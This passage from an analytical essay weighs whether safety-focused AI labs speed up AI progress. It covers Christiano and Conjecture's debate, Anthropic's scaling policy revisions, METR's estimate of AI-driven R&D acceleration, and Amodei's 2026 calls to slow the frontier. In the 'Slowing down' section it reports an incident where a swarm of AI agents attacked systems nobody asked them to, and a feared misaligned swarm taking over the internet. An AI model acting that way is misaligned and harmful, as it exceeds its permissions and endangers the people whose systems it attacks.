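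Christiano was probably right about the prompting trick. If GPT-3 could barely use it, wider knowledge of it in 2020 would have had little direct effect. But o1 better supports Miotti and his coauthor on the larger question of whether labs quickly use every good idea. Even people who knew about the method underrated it, and a public announcement redirected a competitor. DeepSeek then needed only four months to release a model of the same kind, which also fits Christiano's picture of an overhang. Nobody knows how much sooner reasoning models could have arrived, so the episode doesn't give a value for r in the break-even calculation.

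### "Differential acceleration"

In April 2023 a LessWrong user answered the post with *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*. The user argued that holding back isn't automatically the safe choice. For example, putting out every small forest fire makes very large fires more likely. The user proposed "differential acceleration", or speeding up the kinds of AI that do most to make society adapt to the danger.

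The essay illustrates this with a heavy pendulum between two buttons. A player wins $1 million if it hits the blue button and nothing if it hits the red one. The pendulum is too heavy to push straight up to the blue button, so the player has to swing it, sometimes towards the red. The author's real-world example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. The author thought it was hardly dangerous, yet did more than any theoretical argument to make people take AI seriously. The bad example was OpenAI, which the author thought gave the public a false sense of control by keeping its models closed and well-behaved.

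A commenter replied that the strategy would work well if people knew where the red button was and could all stop just before reaching it, but that neither was true of AGI. The author answered that people can choose what to accelerate, and doubted that Stable Diffusion had made AGI noticeably more likely. If the author is right, Stable Diffusion is a weak counterexample, because Miotti and his coauthor had objected to speeding up progress towards AGI.

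## Safety-motivated labs at the frontier, 2023 to 2026

In the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano said he thought both OpenAI and Anthropic were bringing AGI closer, but he judged Anthropic more kindly because it accelerated AI much less and had a more credible claim to be safer than its competitors. He didn't think the case against OpenAI was obvious, and he wanted critics to argue it in detail instead of repeating the conclusion in stronger moral language.

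Miotti, replying for Conjecture, said the companies should explain their own reasoning. He asked OpenAI in particular for a concrete account of why accelerating AI was altruistic. Another commenter, new to the field, found the reasoning behind Anthropic's plan "completely illegible" because outsiders could see only a company building something like ChatGPT and doing some safety research. Anthropic published an explanation on 8 March 2023, three weeks after the post.

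### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety research needs the most capable models:

1. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and are hard or impossible to work on without such systems.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were debate and Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces much of the human feedback with written principles and feedback from an AI.
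3. Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow, because they will have to rely on them in future models.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Christiano had expected debate to give interesting results on much smaller models than it did, which supports the second reason. But all four are reasons to have access to very capable models, and none requires a safety-motivated lab to build them first. A lab a few months behind the leader could do nearly the same research. Anthropic said it worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", which is a reason to stay close to the leader but not to overtake it.

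Anthropic acknowledged "a difficult trade-off" between this research and the danger of accelerating AI. It might have preferred the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but thought it had to prepare for a fast one. It also accepted that making advanced AI safe might be impossible. In that case, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others so they could help prevent dangerous AI from being built.

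Anthropic also defended RLHF as real safety research, arguing that Constitutional AI and its work on debate would have been impossible without it. It wrote that members of its founding team had shown that larger models improve predictably and had then led the effort to train GPT-3. Critics count this as the founders' first large acceleration of AI. It does little harm to Anthropic's case if Christiano was right that progress did good until about GPT-3. But if Conjecture was right that GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the field on a more dangerous path, the founders had done much of the damage before the company existed.

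Defenders reply that somebody would have scaled up language models anyway. They argue that if safety-minded people had stayed out, the leading companies would now care less about the danger, and that progress, once it began, would have been faster because computers would have been cheaper (the overhang argument). Nobody can check either claim directly.

### What became of the limits

In 2023 Anthropic described three limits on its contribution to the AI race. It generally didn't publish its capabilities research. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Finally, it planned to promise publicly not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

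Anthropic committed in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The second version, from October 2024, kept this commitment, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter standards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

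Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For AI research, this means models that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The first situation is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor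 with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

This does not cover the case that people who fear a race worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic may still choose to delay in that case, but it has not promised to.

The policy also formally recognizes the argument that others would do the same work anyway. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report that sets out the reasoning. The company must also describe the benefits, if any, of advancing the frontier. This partly answers Shah's objection that the argument can show only that the harm is small.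 But the company judges the benefits itself, and the policy requires only an explanation, which is a much lower standard than the overwhelming case that Miotti and his coauthor demanded.

Their other reply was that small accelerations add up when everyone excuses themselves in this way. Anthropic in effect conceded this by calling its difficulty "a collective action problem", a situation in which each company's sensible choice leads to a bad result for all. Anthropic's plan for changing this situation was to set an example, do research and lobby for rules that would bind everyone.

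The other two limits have lasted better. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access until then. But holding a model back does less to slow AI than it did in 2022, because a company can now use an unreleased model to build the next one.

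### How much faster

The best measurement of this effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

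METR's estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

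In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) writes that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions serve the same purpose as the old rule against publishing capabilities research and Conjecture's secrecy rules. They also have the same drawback, because the public must either trust the company on safety or rely on the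 few people who have seen the evidence, who have not always agreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR measured how fast Anthropic moves, not how much Anthropic speeds up the whole field. Shah's rule from 2023 roughly estimates the direct part of that effect as the time everyone else would have needed to get equally far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company had a lead of several months when it held Mythos back. If so, the direct acceleration at that point was also several months. In October, about eight months after it first had Mythos, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos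 at exploiting software flaws. That is only one skill, however, and the Chinese developers may have learned something from Mythos after its release.

Shah's rule leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals, which may matter more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the combined revenue of the frontier companies he charted, which excluded Google's Gemini, grew faster: 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. But without Anthropic, some of its customers would have bought from a competitor, and its researchers might have been speeding up OpenAI instead.

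Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. OpenAI introduced those models, so the acceleration is not evidence that Anthropic in particular caused it. Still, Anthropic is now a leader, which makes it hard to maintain Christiano's first reason for preferring it, that it accelerated AI much less than OpenAI did. The case for Anthropic therefore depends mainly on his second reason, that it makes AI safer than it would otherwise be.

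### The race to the top

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a company that shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed puts pressure on others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Other companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry.

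This differs from the argument that a careful organisation should reach AGI before a careless one. Amodei denies that his strategy is to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. The benefit comes from influence over other companies, so it could be large even if one of them got to AGI first.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, challenged Amodei to reconcile this strategy with Anthropic's actions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine complaints. Four were about speed: a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. Others concerned the weakened scaling policy and a leaked draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin also objected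 to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place."

Amodei answered that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year at a commercial cost. These included supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had backed export controls, clashed with the US Department of War and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

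He said Calvin's four complaints about speed concerned ordinary business that predated his own call for a slowdown, and he defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have handled some of the other matters, including the draft bill, better.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, which counts against the suspicion that its safety case is only an excuse for profit. But it doesn't address the complaints about speed. Most of the items make misuse harder or help governments regulate AI, and only the delay to Mythos clearly slowed the release of a frontier model. A company could do everything on the list and still speed up AGI enough to outweigh the benefit of its safety work. Evidence of how much safer Anthropic has made other companies would settle the matter, but Amodei mostly offers his own experience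 of recruitment.

He has since conceded part of the critics' case. In the November essay he wrote that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a note that it still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. This is hard to reconcile with the comment about second place.

It also changes what Anthropic has to justify. Staying near the frontier may be justified even if taking the lead is not, because a close second would keep much of the influence and push the frontier forward less. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws its competitors into both. Accepting a faster race to superintelligence in exchange for better safety practices is a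 bad trade if the best practices on offer are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, but may be a good one if they would be enough, as Amodei believes. As with Christiano and Soares, this disagreement about speed is partly about how hard alignment is.

### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) also argued that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

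This resembles the 2023 post's conclusion, but Amodei rejects its timing. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't significantly deceive or manipulate people, and studying them to align later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from current models, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

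Christiano had made almost the same claim, that time close to the danger was worth far more than time in 2023. Soares would disagree, since he thought the slowest research needed to start early. But even if Amodei is right that a year was worth little in 2023, using it up may still have done harm. If faster progress then brought the dangerous period forward without lengthening it, researchers gained no time for the work Amodei considers valuable, and society has had less time to prepare.

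Under the September plan, Anthropic would do little on its own. The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a limit that applies equally to every company tends to favor whichever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

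Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan, which matters for the argument that others would press on regardless. If the heads of rival companies also want to slow down, at least some of them might do so, provided they could trust everyone else to do the same.

In the November essay, Amodei announced the first steps that would slow Anthropic itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

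In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how short the wait was. He had earlier compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the September plan to slowing to 50 km/h when the only safe thing was to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei says would make a great difference. Both totals overstate the delay, because the company's staff can keep improving its models with help from older ones during each wait.

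Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and "a first small step". They show that a leading lab can slow itself a little without waiting for its rivals, which goes beyond what the February policy promised. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Miotti and his coauthor would have had the company stop until it could show that continuing was safe.
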